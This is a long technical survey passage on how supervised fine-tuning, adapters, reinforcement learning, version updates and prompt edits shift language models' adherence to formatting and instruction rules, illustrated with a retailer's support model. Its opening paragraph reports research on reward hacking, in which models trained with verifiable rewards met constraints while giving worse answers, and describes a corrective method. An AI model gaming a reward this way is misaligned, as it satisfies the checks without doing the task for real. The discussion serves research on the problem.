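*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) finds the same pattern in publicly released checkpoints, which satisfied more constraints after RLVR but gave lower-quality responses. Its remedy, CALIF, adds a bonus based on how likely the frozen starting model would be to give the response if the prompt contained the request without the constraints. A list of bold keywords is an unlikely answer to a question about flower prices, so it would get only a small bonus. Across models from 1.7B to 8B, CALIF improved IFBench scores while keeping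 quality near or above its level before training. It adds little computation because it needs no separate judge. However, an unusual rule can also make a good answer unlikely under the request alone, so the retailer would still have to check whether the bonus discourages its closing line.

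## What supervised fine-tunes and adapters do to rule-following

Version 1 of the retailer's model came from SFT on staff answers, without a reward. SFT can change rule-following as much as a reward can, but its effect depends on whether the people or models that wrote the examples followed the rules.

### How imitation changes adherence

Let $p_{\text{ex}}(y \mid x)$ be the distribution that the example responses to prompt $x$ come from. The average SFT loss for that prompt is

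$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{ex}}}[-\log p(y \mid x)] = H(p_{\text{ex}}) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ex}} \,\|\, p),$$

where $H(p_{\text{ex}})$, the entropy of the examples, doesn't depend on the model. The loss is lowest when $p$ matches $p_{\text{ex}}$, so a model that reached this point would follow each rule exactly as often as the examples do. If only 10% of the staff answers fit within 80 words, adherence to that rule moves towards 10%, even if version 0 followed it 95% of the time and every training prompt states it. Adherence to the ban on bullet points moves towards 100%, because the staff wrote in paragraphs.

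SFT can also teach habits that reinforcement learning is unlikely to, such as signing replies with a staff member's name, because in SFT the model doesn't have to sample them first.

The earlier example with a length rule shows how far apart the two methods can end up. Before training, 10% of the model's replies were correct and short, 30% were correct and long, and the other 60% were wrong. Suppose training continues until every reply is correct, and let $q = 0.4$ be the starting probability of a correct reply. Any distribution $p$ that contains only correct replies satisfies

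$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0) = \log\frac{1}{q} + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p \,\|\, p_0(\cdot \mid \text{correct})\bigr).$$

The second term is zero only if $p$ keeps the original proportions among correct replies. A reward for correctness leads to exactly that distribution as its KL penalty vanishes, so in theory it makes the model fully correct with the smallest possible change. SFT leads to whatever distribution the examples have:

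| Training | Correct (%) | Short (%) | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Reward for correctness | 100 | 25 | 0.92 |
| SFT on correct, long replies | 100 | 0 | 1.20 |
| SFT on correct, short replies | 100 | 100 | 2.30 |

Changing a model less does not necessarily make it follow rules better. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on short replies moves the model furthest from its starting point and gives perfect adherence to the rule. In this example, SFT produces worse adherence than training with the reward only if fewer than 25% of the SFT examples are short.

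In practice, fine-tuning stops before the loss reaches its minimum. The training examples also cover only some kinds of prompt, while the updated weights affect responses to all prompts. The formula doesn't predict how the model will respond to the kinds of prompt the examples don't cover.

### Shorter answers after learning new facts

A fine-tuned model can carry the style of its training examples over to unrelated requests. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, trained Qwen3-4B on questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them rose from 53.5% to 83.5%. On IFEval prompts, which are unrelated to these authors, its average response shrank from 1,721 characters to 572, and its score fell by 9.4 points.

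Prashant and colleagues suggest that the shorter responses explain part of the fall, which is plausible because a 572-character response cannot meet a 300-word minimum. But shorter responses may also have made some rules easier to follow, such as the comma ban. There are no results by constraint type, so the 9.4-point fall could be the net effect of larger losses and some gains. The same shift toward shorter responses might look like an improvement for the retailer, whose rule is a maximum of 80 words.

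The same study also trained models on chemistry questions and on instructions in Galician, a language with little training data. IFEval scores fell in every case, both with SFT of all the weights and with LoRA adapters:

| Model and new task | IFEval change after full SFT (points) | IFEval change after LoRA (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, author facts | −9.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, chemistry | −17.6 | −2.1 |
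| Qwen3-4B, Galician | −25.1 | −45.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, author facts | −21.7 | −15.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, chemistry | −23.3 | −2.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, Galician | −16.7 | −16.7 |

The average loss was 19.0 points with full SFT and 15.4 with LoRA. An adapter can disrupt rule-following as much as full training while it is in place. These losses may be larger than necessary, because the researchers chose the checkpoint that did best on the new task without considering IFEval.

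The last row may also rest on very few prompts, because every IFEval change reported for Llama-3-8B on Galician, across ten methods, is a multiple of 1/24, allowing for rounding. If the test had 24 prompts, a fall of 16.7 points would be a net loss of four prompts.

### An adapter labelled "instruction-tuned"

In *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following*, Zou (2026) tests whether an adapter trained on instructions improves rule-following. The paper compares a base model with two LoRA adapters, one trained for numeric reasoning and one for following instructions. The numeric score is the share of problems on which the final number is right.

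| Version | Numeric score | IFEval prompt-level accuracy | IFEval constraint-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.133 | 0.250 | 0.313 |
| Numeric adapter | 0.309 | 0.179 | 0.271 |
| Instruction adapter | 0.632 | 0.143 | 0.271 |

The instruction adapter produced a much larger numeric gain than the numeric adapter did, but both lowered IFEval accuracy. Zou suggests that instruction tuning may have made answers more regular in format, which would help a program find the right number without making the model better at following constraints. This fits the account of imitation above, but the paper doesn't describe the training examples, so we can't check what habits they contained.

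#### How many prompts the test contained

The paper doesn't give the size of its IFEval test, but it can't be the full benchmark, because no whole number of passes out of 541 prompts rounds to the reported prompt-level accuracy of 0.143. The smallest test that fits all three prompt-level accuracies has 28 prompts, with 7, 5 and 4 passes. The constraint-level accuracies fit 15, 13 and 13 passes out of 48 constraints. Multiples of these numbers would also fit.

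If there were 28 prompts, the instruction adapter's fall from 0.250 to 0.143 is a net loss of three prompts. McNemar's test cannot give a $p$-value below 0.25 for that loss, even if no prompt improved. The net loss at the constraint level is two constraints.

The breakdown by constraint type is even less reliable, because 48 constraints spread over 25 types would leave about two per type. Accuracy fell from 0.5 to 0 on response-language rules, by 0.2 on format rules, and by 1.0 on including required keywords. It rose on letter frequency and on avoiding commas. These shifts look like reallocation from some types to others, though the fall for response language could be one constraint out of two. Zou also treats the shifts as descriptive and advises caution with rare types.

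The starting score of 25% is also puzzling. The model here appears to be Qwen3-8B, since the results match a Qwen3-8B run listed elsewhere in the paper, but Senthil Kumar measured Qwen3-8B at 75% on IFEval without thinking. An unsuitable prompt format, truncated responses or a version without instruction tuning could explain the gap. Any of these could also help explain why the numeric score started so low and rose so much.

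#### What the drift score measures

To summarise other runs, Zou uses a drift score, defined as the gain in the numeric score minus the gain in IFEval prompt-level accuracy. For the instruction adapter above, it is

$$0.499 - (-0.107) = 0.606.$$

More than four fifths of this comes from the numeric gain. If IFEval accuracy had risen by 0.3 instead of falling, the drift score would still have been about 0.2. So a positive score means only that the numeric score improved more than IFEval did. This matters for interpreting the repeated runs, where "rank" sets the size of the adapter:

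| Model and adapter | Runs | Drift score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, rank 16 | 5 | 0.511 ± 0.178 |
| Qwen3-8B, rank 8 | 5 | 0.495 ± 0.150 |
| Qwen3-14B, rank 16 | 2 | 0.667 ± 0.014 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rank 16 | 2 | 0.394 ± 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rank 32 | 1 | 0.471 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rank 16, attention layers only | 1 | −0.040 |

The score was positive for all five seeds of Qwen3-8B at both ranks, so the mismatch between the two gains is not limited to one run. But the scores alone don't show that IFEval accuracy fell in each run.

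The exception, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained with a small learning rate and with only its attention layers adapted. Those settings can't be the whole explanation, because four other models trained the same way scored between 0.284 and 0.617. A score near zero could mean that both measures rose, both fell or neither changed, so it doesn't show that the model kept its rule-following ability.

The IFBench results are more informative because they give accuracy before and after training. Qwen3-8B fell from 12.2% to 11.2%, Qwen3-14B from 14.3% to 11.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 13.9% to 11.9%. With roughly 300 prompts, this means the models passed about three, eight and six fewer prompts, respectively, after training. But all three improved on FollowBench's rule-based score. Together, the results are a good reason not to rely on the label "instruction-tuned", but only weak evidence that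 such adapters make rule-following worse.

### Whether reinforcement learning preserves more

The derivation above suggests that training a model on its own responses should change it less than training it on responses from another source. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with RLVR in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, using four instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on mathematics or programming problems, then measured 15 kinds of behaviour, including instruction-following on IFEval.

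The mean absolute change across all models and behaviours was 4.96 points after SFT and 1.53 after RLVR. SFT produced improvements about as often as losses. Using a margin of 5 points, the researchers classified 18 of the 60 combinations of model and behaviour as shifted after SFT and three after RLVR.

None of the three RLVR shifts was on IFEval, which is encouraging for rule-following but doesn't show that IFEval scores stayed the same. Another ten RLVR results were indeterminate, meaning the data could neither confirm nor rule out a shift.

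SFT clearly damaged rule-following in at least one case. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on worked mathematics solutions, its IFEval score had fallen by 7.39 points at the first checkpoint tested (a net loss of 40 of the 541 prompts) and by 11.83 points at the end (a net loss of 64). Since more than half of the damage had occurred by the first checkpoint, Elcock and colleagues doubt that stopping early would fully prevent it.

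The comparison doesn't isolate the difference between imitation and reward. The RLVR runs had a KL penalty that ordinary SFT lacked. SFT also used a learning rate four times as high for mathematics and twice as high for programming, and took more than twice as many training steps. Each combination of model, method and task had only one run. So the results favour these RLVR settings over these SFT settings, and some of the advantage may come from the KL penalty, lower learning rates and fewer steps.

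In the MathIF experiments, three of the four models also followed the rules on fewer prompts after SFT than after reinforcement learning alone. Both studies used tasks whose answers a program can check, and neither compared the methods on examples written to follow the rules, where SFT should have an advantage.

A model can also keep more of its old behaviour overall but lose a particular rule. The models that stopped boxing their answers or surrounded SQL queries with prose did so during reinforcement learning. On safety, *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports that longer training with ordinary SFT or DPO increased vulnerability to jailbreak prompts more than training with methods that added a KL penalty or combined SFT with a preference term.

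### Ways to limit the damage

The most direct fix is to change the training examples. The retailer could shorten the staff answers to 80 words, remove the signatures and add the closing line. A model that follows the rules would then have the lowest loss. This might not protect rules that never come up in the examples, such as a request for JSON.

#### Staying close to the starting model

Elcock and colleagues also tested SFT with a KL penalty, which minimises

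$$L(\theta) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0).$$

Across 112 measurements on two 3B models, the average absolute change was 4.68 points without the penalty, 4.26 with $\beta = 0.05$ and 2.29 with $\beta = 0.5$. These averages cover every behaviour, so we can't tell from them how much the penalty helped on IFEval alone. The penalty also reduces changes that the owner wants. In the retailer's case, it would limit the staff's clearer explanations as well as the 120-word answers.

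#### Adjusting the learning rate to the loss

Prashant and colleagues instead slow training down when the examples are hard for the model to predict. Their method, FINCH, relies on an upper bound for how much one training step can increase the loss on old tasks. With learning rate $\eta_i$ and current training loss $L_i$, the argument runs as follows:

1. A step changes the log-probability of an old response by at most a constant times $\eta_i$ times the size of the gradient, plus a smaller term.
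2. The gradient depends on the gap between the model's predictions and the examples, so its size is at most a constant times $\sqrt{L_i}$.
3. Combining the two gives

$$\text{increase in old-task loss} \;\le\; C_1\,\eta_i\sqrt{L_i} + C_2\,\eta_i^2 L_i .$$

With a fixed learning rate, the bound is largest early in training, when the loss is high. FINCH sets $\eta_i$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{L_i}$, which keeps the main term constant. The learning rate is half its base value when the loss is 4 and twice its base value when the loss is 0.25. In practice, the method uses a running average of the loss and caps the learning rate.

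The table compares FINCH with ordinary SFT and with SFT at a small fixed learning rate. The new-task score is accuracy for author facts and chemistry. For Galician, it is how often a judge model preferred the trained model's Galician to the original model's, counting ties.

| Model and new task | New-task score, SFT (%) | New-task score, small rate (%) | New-task score, FINCH (%) | IFEval change, small rate (points) | IFEval change, FINCH (points) |
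|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, author facts | 83.5 | 65.8 | 83.3 | +3.1 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, chemistry | 62.5 | 56.7 | 65.0 | +4.9 | −4.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, Galician | 89.0 | 77.5 | 90.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, author facts | 83.3 | 69.5 | 84.3 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, chemistry | 55.8 | 51.7 | 56.7 | −5.2 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, Galician | 97.0 | 94.0 | 98.5 | −4.1 | 0.0 |

FINCH learned the new tasks about as well as ordinary SFT and avoided nearly all of the loss on IFEval. A small fixed learning rate also protected IFEval scores fairly well, but the models learned less. These changes are net figures and could hide flips. The paper's claim that FINCH reduces forgetting by 93% also rests on a net figure, which adds signed changes across four benchmarks and so lets gains offset losses.

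The theory is less conclusive than the results because it gives only an upper bound, assumes a simpler optimiser than the experiments used, and concerns the loss on old tasks, not whether a response passes a rule. FINCH also leaves the SFT objective unchanged. It may stop customer-service training from disrupting JSON output, but it does not train the model to write 80-word replies when the examples have 120 words.

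#### Choosing examples with less side effect

SAFE-DRIFT, by Jung and colleagues, selects training examples that should improve a target skill without changing the model's responses to a separate set of reference prompts. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights, they approximate the KL divergence on the reference prompts as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive those responses are to each direction of change. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the target skill, the method looks for the change that lowers this loss most while keeping the KL estimate below a chosen limit. When that limit and a second limit on the total size of the change both matter, the best direction is

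$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; -(F + \alpha I)^{-1} g,$$

where the two limits determine $\alpha$. Suppose two directions would help the target skill equally, but the reference responses are 25 times as sensitive to the first. With sensitivities of 25 and 1 and $\alpha = 1$, the update moves $1/26$ in the first direction for every $1/2$ in the second, or 13 times as far in the safer one. SAFE-DRIFT then picks the examples whose combined gradients come closest to this update.

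In the experiment with IFEval, rule-following was the skill to improve, and general knowledge was the behaviour to protect. Jung and colleagues selected 5% of a pool of 100,000 instruction examples to train OLMo-2-7B, a base model without instruction tuning. The table gives the mean change and standard deviation over three seeds:

| Selection method | IFEval prompt-level change (points) | IFEval constraint-level change (points) | MMLU change (points) |
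|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +3.5 ± 2.4 | +3.7 ± 1.9 | −0.8 ± 1.4 |
| Similar gradients to the target (LESS) | +2.2 ± 1.5 | +2.6 ± 1.2 | +0.5 ± 0.8 |
| SAFE-DRIFT | +4.1 ± 2.1 | +4.6 ± 1.9 | +0.5 ± 0.4 |

SAFE-DRIFT had the highest average scores on IFEval, but its lead over random selection was well within the variation between seeds. The experiment therefore doesn't show that careful selection improves rule-following more than random selection does. It also wasn't designed to test whether SAFE-DRIFT can protect rule-following during training on something else.

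The retailer would need that second use, with customer questions and the four rules as its reference prompts. But it also wants better answers to those prompts, so the helpful and harmful changes may overlap heavily. Jung and colleagues found such an overlap when they trained a model on medical questions. Compared with random selection, SAFE-DRIFT reduced the drop in the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, from 6.9 points to 3.8, but it also reduced the gain on the medical test from 3.3 points to 1.5.

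## What happens over a series of model versions

Small sets of flips can add up over several updates, so the retailer's model may no longer behave like version 0 even if the total stays steady after every change. Comparing each version only with the one before it won't show how much the model's behavior has changed since version 0.

### How flips accumulate

Suppose version 0 passes 75% of the test prompts, and each update changes 5% of all prompts from fail to pass and another 5% from pass to fail. The pass rate stays at 75% after any number of updates. The number of prompts whose result differs from version 0 depends on which prompts flip in each update.

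If flips strike independently, an update treats all passing prompts alike and all failing prompts alike, whatever earlier updates did to them. A passing prompt then starts to fail with probability $0.05/0.75 = 1/15$, and a failing prompt starts to pass with probability $0.05/0.25 = 1/5$. After two updates, the share of all prompts that passed under version 0 and now fail is

$$0.75\left[\tfrac{14}{15}\cdot\tfrac{1}{15} + \tfrac{1}{15}\cdot\tfrac{4}{5}\right] \approx 8.7\%.$$

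The first term covers prompts that still pass after the first update but fail after the second, and the other covers prompts that start failing after the first update and still fail after the second. An equal share of prompts has gone from failing to passing, so 17.3% now have a different result than in version 0. The flips from the two updates add up to 20%, but that total counts twice the 1.3% of prompts that flipped and then flipped back.

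More generally, let $a$ be the steady pass rate, $u$ the probability that a passing prompt starts to fail and $v$ the probability that a failing prompt starts to pass. After $k$ independent updates, the share that differs from version 0 is

$$D_k = 2a(1-a)\left[1-(1-u-v)^k\right],$$

which here equals $0.375\,[1-(11/15)^k]$. The limit of 37.5% is how often two unrelated models with 75% accuracy would disagree.

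Correlated flips can make the difference smaller or larger. At one extreme, the second update undoes the first, as when an owner removes a LoRA adapter, and the final results match the original ones. The table compares independent flips with two other cases. In the "borderline" case, only 20% of the prompts ever flip, and their results after each update are independent coin tosses. In the "new prompts" case, no prompt flips twice.

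| Updates | Independent flips (%) | Same borderline prompts (%) | New prompts each time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 17.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 22.7 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| 5 | 29.5 | 10.0 | 50.0 |

All three columns have the same total score, 75%, and the same number of flips per update. If the flips are independent, only 53% of the prompts pass in all six versions, so a customer who needs a particular kind of reply every time would notice the changes much more than you'd expect from the total score.

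Real updates probably mix these cases. Near misses flip easily in both directions, as Dutta and colleagues found for compressed models, which makes the borderline case more likely. Training that keeps pushing in the same direction makes the pattern in the last column more likely. Suppose each update makes a reply 15 words longer, from 60 words to 75 and then to 90. The reply meets the 80-word limit after the first update but not after the second. Further updates of this kind would not bring it back under the limit, and the losses would be concentrated in one rule.

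### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known comparison of language model versions used closed models. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. The prime-number results that Michaelov and colleagues cite come from this paper.

Three of their tests used simple formatting rules on sentences from research papers: add a comma to each word, remove quotation marks, and capitalise each letter. GPT-4's accuracy on the single rules changed by −2, +4 and −1 points between March and June. But accuracy fell by 9.2 points when a prompt combined the comma and capitalisation rules, and by 24 points when it combined the comma and quotation mark rules.

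If success on each rule were independent, falls of 2 points and 1 point could lower the combined score by at most 3 points. So the June version had become worse at following the rules together. For example, it tended to put a comma after every character instead of every word. A test suite that checked one rule per prompt would have missed nearly all of this decline.

GPT-4 also got worse at following other format rules between March and June. When asked to answer yes or no in square brackets, it complied 99.5% of the time in March but only 0.5% in June, when it used the brackets but capitalised the answer. On 50 programming problems, the share of unedited responses that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version wrapped its code in backticks even though the prompt asked for code only. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version solved 70%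 of the problems, while the March version stayed at 52%. GPT-4 had become better at programming but worse at following the format rule, so a program that used its output directly would still have broken.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much answers vary when the version stays the same. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed. Running the March version twice changed 2.8% of them, and running the June version twice changed 7.0%. Most of the changes therefore came from the update. On a medical exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed, while its accuracy fell by only 4.2 points, from 86.6% to 82.4%. Some of those changes may have been from one wrong answer to another, so at most 12.2% of answers switched between right and wrong.

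### Requirements that nobody wrote down

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) followed individual requirements over more versions, including open-weight ones. They compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3, 3.1 and 3.3, and three versions of GPT-4o released between May and November 2024. They studied what happens to requirements that matter to a developer but don't appear in the prompt.

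The update experiment used 20 requirements for each of three tasks, which were giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. Some requirements came from published prompts, and others from a language model that brainstormed possible failures or examined actual ones. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, rotated so that every requirement appeared equally often. A script or a language model checked each response against all 20. In a manual check, the language model's verdicts agreed with human ones 95.6% of the time.

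Most requirements stayed stable or improved when the model changed, but 22.9% of cases (one requirement under one prompt and one update) regressed. When the prompt did not state the requirement, 5.9% of cases regressed by more than 20%, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. For example, the August version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce product descriptions that readers could skim.

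The large regressions are the stronger evidence. Each task had only about 100 test examples, so a single example changes the score by about a percentage point, and the 22.9% may include many falls due to chance. The results also combine Llama with GPT-4o, and Llama-3.3 differs from Llama-3 by much more than one small fine-tune. The retailer shouldn't expect the same rates from its own updates.

The gap probably exists because an unstated requirement depends only on the model's defaults. These are often good enough. Across three models, 41.1% of unstated requirements were met at least 98% of the time, as were 70.7% of those about format. If version 0 happens to greet customers by name, the retailer may not think to write that into the system prompt, and an update can then change the default without breaking any rule there.

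Putting every requirement in the prompt can make models follow them less reliably. When Yang and colleagues stated one requirement at a time, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. Some requirements conflicted, but the models met others less often for no obvious reason. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, became 63.9% less likely to mention whether transport was available. So a retailer that adds a sentence to the system prompt after each regression may fix that failure and cause others.

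Yang and colleagues also built a search that chooses which requirements to state in a prompt. On prompts written for Llama-3.3-70B, it raised average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%, partly by leaving out requirements the model met anyway. But the omitted requirements are more likely than stated ones to suffer a large regression at the next model update, so Yang and colleagues advise developers to keep checking the full list and to choose again which requirements to state whenever the model changes.

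### Scores after each stage of training

The Allen Institute for AI released the weights from every training stage of two open model families, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, which allows a closer look at each step. Both families went through SFT, then preference training with DPO, then reinforcement learning. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports IFEval scores for three model sizes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) also reports scores on IFBench, which didn't exist when Tülu 3 came out. Olmo 3 includes Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering, and Instruct models, which answer directly.

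| Model | IFEval: SFT (%) | IFEval: DPO (%) | IFEval: RL (%) | IFBench: SFT (%) | IFBench: DPO (%) | IFBench: RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | – | – | – |
| Tülu 3 70B | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 | – | – | – |
| Tülu 3 405B | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 | – | – | – |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.8 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
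| Olmo 3 7B Think | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 83.7 | 82.3 | 89.0 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think (longer RL) | 83.7 | 82.3 | 93.8 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 68.1 |

Every model finished above its SFT score, but that is less reassuring for the retailer than it looks because the developers trained for this result. The Tülu 3 team generated SFT examples for all 25 of IFEval's constraint types and used the same types again for DPO and reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 team also included rule-following data in every stage. They also tried several settings for SFT and DPO and used benchmark scores to choose which checkpoints to keep, so a checkpoint with badly damaged rule-following was less likely to be used in the next stage.

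DPO lowered both scores for the Think models at both sizes, although Ettinger and colleagues write that precise instruction-following improves across the stages. Reinforcement learning then more than made up the loss. The 7B model's IFEval score fell by 2.0 points. This drop is probably real, because the 7B scores are averages of three runs, and repeated runs of the same model on IFEval varied with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. The size of the 32B model's drop is uncertain, because it is 1.4 points in this table and 3.3 in another table of the same paper.

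The two benchmarks can also show different amounts of change in the same model. Over the two training stages after SFT, the 32B Instruct model gained only 1.1 points on IFEval but 10 points on IFBench. Someone who tracked only IFEval would have concluded that those stages had barely affected its rule-following.

Gains in rule-following sometimes came with lower scores on ordinary requests. The 32B Think model scored 69.1% on AlpacaEval 2, which rates answers to such requests, after SFT, 78.6% after DPO and 74.2% after reinforcement learning. When Ettinger and colleagues extended the reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, the model's IFBench score rose by 20.5 points, but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell back to 69.1%. They had seen a similar trade-off in a smaller model trained with reinforcement learning on IFEval-style data alone, and had prevented it by mixing in ordinary chat prompts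 scored by a judge. The 32B run used such a mixture, and its AlpacaEval 2 score still fell. The loss isn't inevitable, though, because the 7B Think model's score rose from 50.6% to 52.1% during reinforcement learning.

Earlier training can also affect the results of a later stage. Ettinger and colleagues' intermediate 7B Instruct model scored 84.7% on IFEval when it received SFT on reasoning examples before its ordinary SFT, compared with 81.0% when it didn't. The retailer therefore can't assume that a fine-tune that was harmless on version 0 will be equally harmless on version 3.

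In a more recent release, reinforcement learning improved instruction-following in English but not in Hindi. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares the model's final SFT checkpoint with a checkpoint after 40 steps of reinforcement learning. Strict prompt-level accuracy on IFEval rose from 66.36% to 82.81%, and IFBench rose from 21.67% to 44.33%. On a Hindi version of IFEval, accuracy fell from 52.71% to 50.59%. Although the small drop in Hindi may be noise, the difference between the English and Hindi results is not.

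These scores are totals, so they don't show how many prompts switched between passing and failing at each stage. Since the weights from each stage are public, anyone could find out by running the same prompts on all of them.

### Repeating the same kind of training

Each stage of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 used a different method. Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *SEIF*, instead repeated one method for several rounds, always with the aim of improving rule-following. Each round has two steps:

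1. One copy of the model learns to add constraints that the current version fails to satisfy. Its reward is the share of constraints the current version breaks, or zero if the instruction contradicts itself or makes no sense.
2. The model trains with GRPO on these new instructions. Its reward is the share of constraints satisfied, according to a frozen copy of itself.

The next round starts from the improved model, which also takes over the judging. IFEval scores rose for three rounds and then stopped rising:

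| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.9 | 76.5 | 77.3 | 78.6 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.8 | 76.9 | 78.0 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.7 |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 74.9 | 76.4 | 78.0 | 80.0 | 79.8 | 79.9 |

Ren and colleagues say the later rounds brought marginal gains for some models and a decline for others. The decline for Distill-Qwen-14B was about one prompt, so it is safer to say that results levelled off.

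Other benchmarks suggest that the rounds also changed what the model was good at. On AgentIF, which tests instructions for agents that use tools, Distill-Qwen-14B rose from 54.5% to 59.7% in round 1, then fell to 58.9% in round 2 and 58.2% in round 3. Its IFEval score rose by 3.6 points over rounds 2 and 3. The final model still beat the original on both tests, but someone using it mainly for agents would have done better to stop after round 1.

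The amount of training in each round mattered too. Ren and colleagues varied the number of epochs (passes through the training data) for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Epochs in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | IFEval (%) | FollowBench (%) | AgentIF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 77.4 | 55.5 | 58.2 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 77.1 | 57.7 | 58.5 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 75.8 | 55.9 | 57.1 |
| 1, 3, 1 | 76.7 | 56.5 | 59.9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 78.6 | 56.7 | 60.4 |
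| 3, 1, 1 | 78.6 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

A model trained three times as long in every round scored lower on IFEval than one trained for a single epoch per round. Ren and colleagues conclude that a model should train heavily at first and lightly later, because too much late training overfits it to the newest instructions. The evidence for that order is weaker than the evidence against overtraining. It rests mainly on a 2.3-point gap on FollowBench, since putting the extra epochs first or last made no difference on IFEval and almost none on AgentIF.

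The gains reported for this model after three rounds also match the best of the six schedules, so choosing the schedule on the same benchmarks may have inflated them slightly. Every round here rewarded rule-following, but the retailer's next update is more likely to target something else, such as correct refunds, with no later round planned to restore the rule-following it weakens.

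## How prompt revisions shift which rules are obeyed

Version 2 of the retailer's model differs from version 1 only in its system prompt, which now asks for warm and thorough replies. A model draws its response from $p_\theta(y \mid s, x)$, where $s$ is the full system prompt and $x$ is the customer's message, so an edit to any part of $s$ can change how often the model follows each rule in it.

### How an edit affects rules it doesn't mention

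Suppose that before the edit 60% of replies are short, 30% are thorough and 6% are both. If the new sentence made the model give only the thorough replies, in their old proportions, adherence to the length rule would fall from 60% to 6/30, or 20%. In general, let $a$ be 1 when a reply follows an old rule and $b$ be 1 when it satisfies the new request. Then

$$P(a=1 \mid b=1) - P(a=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)}{P(b=1)}.$$

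Like a reward, a new request makes the model follow an old rule less often if replies that satisfy the request tend to break the rule. The retailer can check for this conflict in advance on a sample of existing replies.

When a prompt contains both a general instruction and a specific one, a real model does more than filter its old replies. It may find a way to satisfy both instructions, or follow the general one and neglect the specific one. Adherence can also fall without an obvious conflict, as it did when Yang and colleagues put 19 requirements in one prompt. Position matters too, since some models followed a constraint more often when it was repeated after their reasoning.

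Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can improve results on some inputs and worsen them on others. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four models on several phrasings of the same tasks. On average, 54% of the variability in results on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example. A phrasing was rarely the best or the worst on every example, so an edit that doesn't change average accuracy can still change the results on many examples.

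Layout can have the same effect. *CaLLM* (2026) ran Gemma 3 without fine-tuning under two templates, a plain instruction format called Alpaca and the model's own chat format. On one set of 19 tasks, the average scores were 0.34 and 0.35, but the chat format lowered scores on free-text tasks and raised them by a similar amount on tasks that required a choice or a label. On another set of eight tasks, the chat format scored 0.21, compared with 0.31 for Alpaca. These scores measure task performance, not adherence to explicit rules.

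### Commey's five prompts

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested directly whether a general improvement to a prompt can make a model break specific rules. The experiment used Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, both compressed to 4 bits and running on a desktop computer. Each model answered 30 cases in each of three suites:

- Extraction cases asked for data such as contact details or invoice fields in JSON. The whole response had to parse as JSON, so a code fence or an opening sentence meant failure.
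- Citation cases asked questions about supplied sources. Depending on the case, the response had to include citation markers and expected terms from the sources, or admit that the sources had no answer.
- Instruction cases covered exact wording, sentence and bullet counts, other format rules and refusals.

Commey ran every case once under each of five prompts, at temperature 0:

- A, the baseline, combined a task prompt with a minimal system prompt.
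- B added a short wrapper telling the model to follow instructions.
- C added generic rules to the end of the user prompt.
- D used a full "improved" system prompt.
- E added general guidance that told the model to keep to any JSON-only, exact-format or source-only requirement in the task.

The table shows how many cases passed every check.

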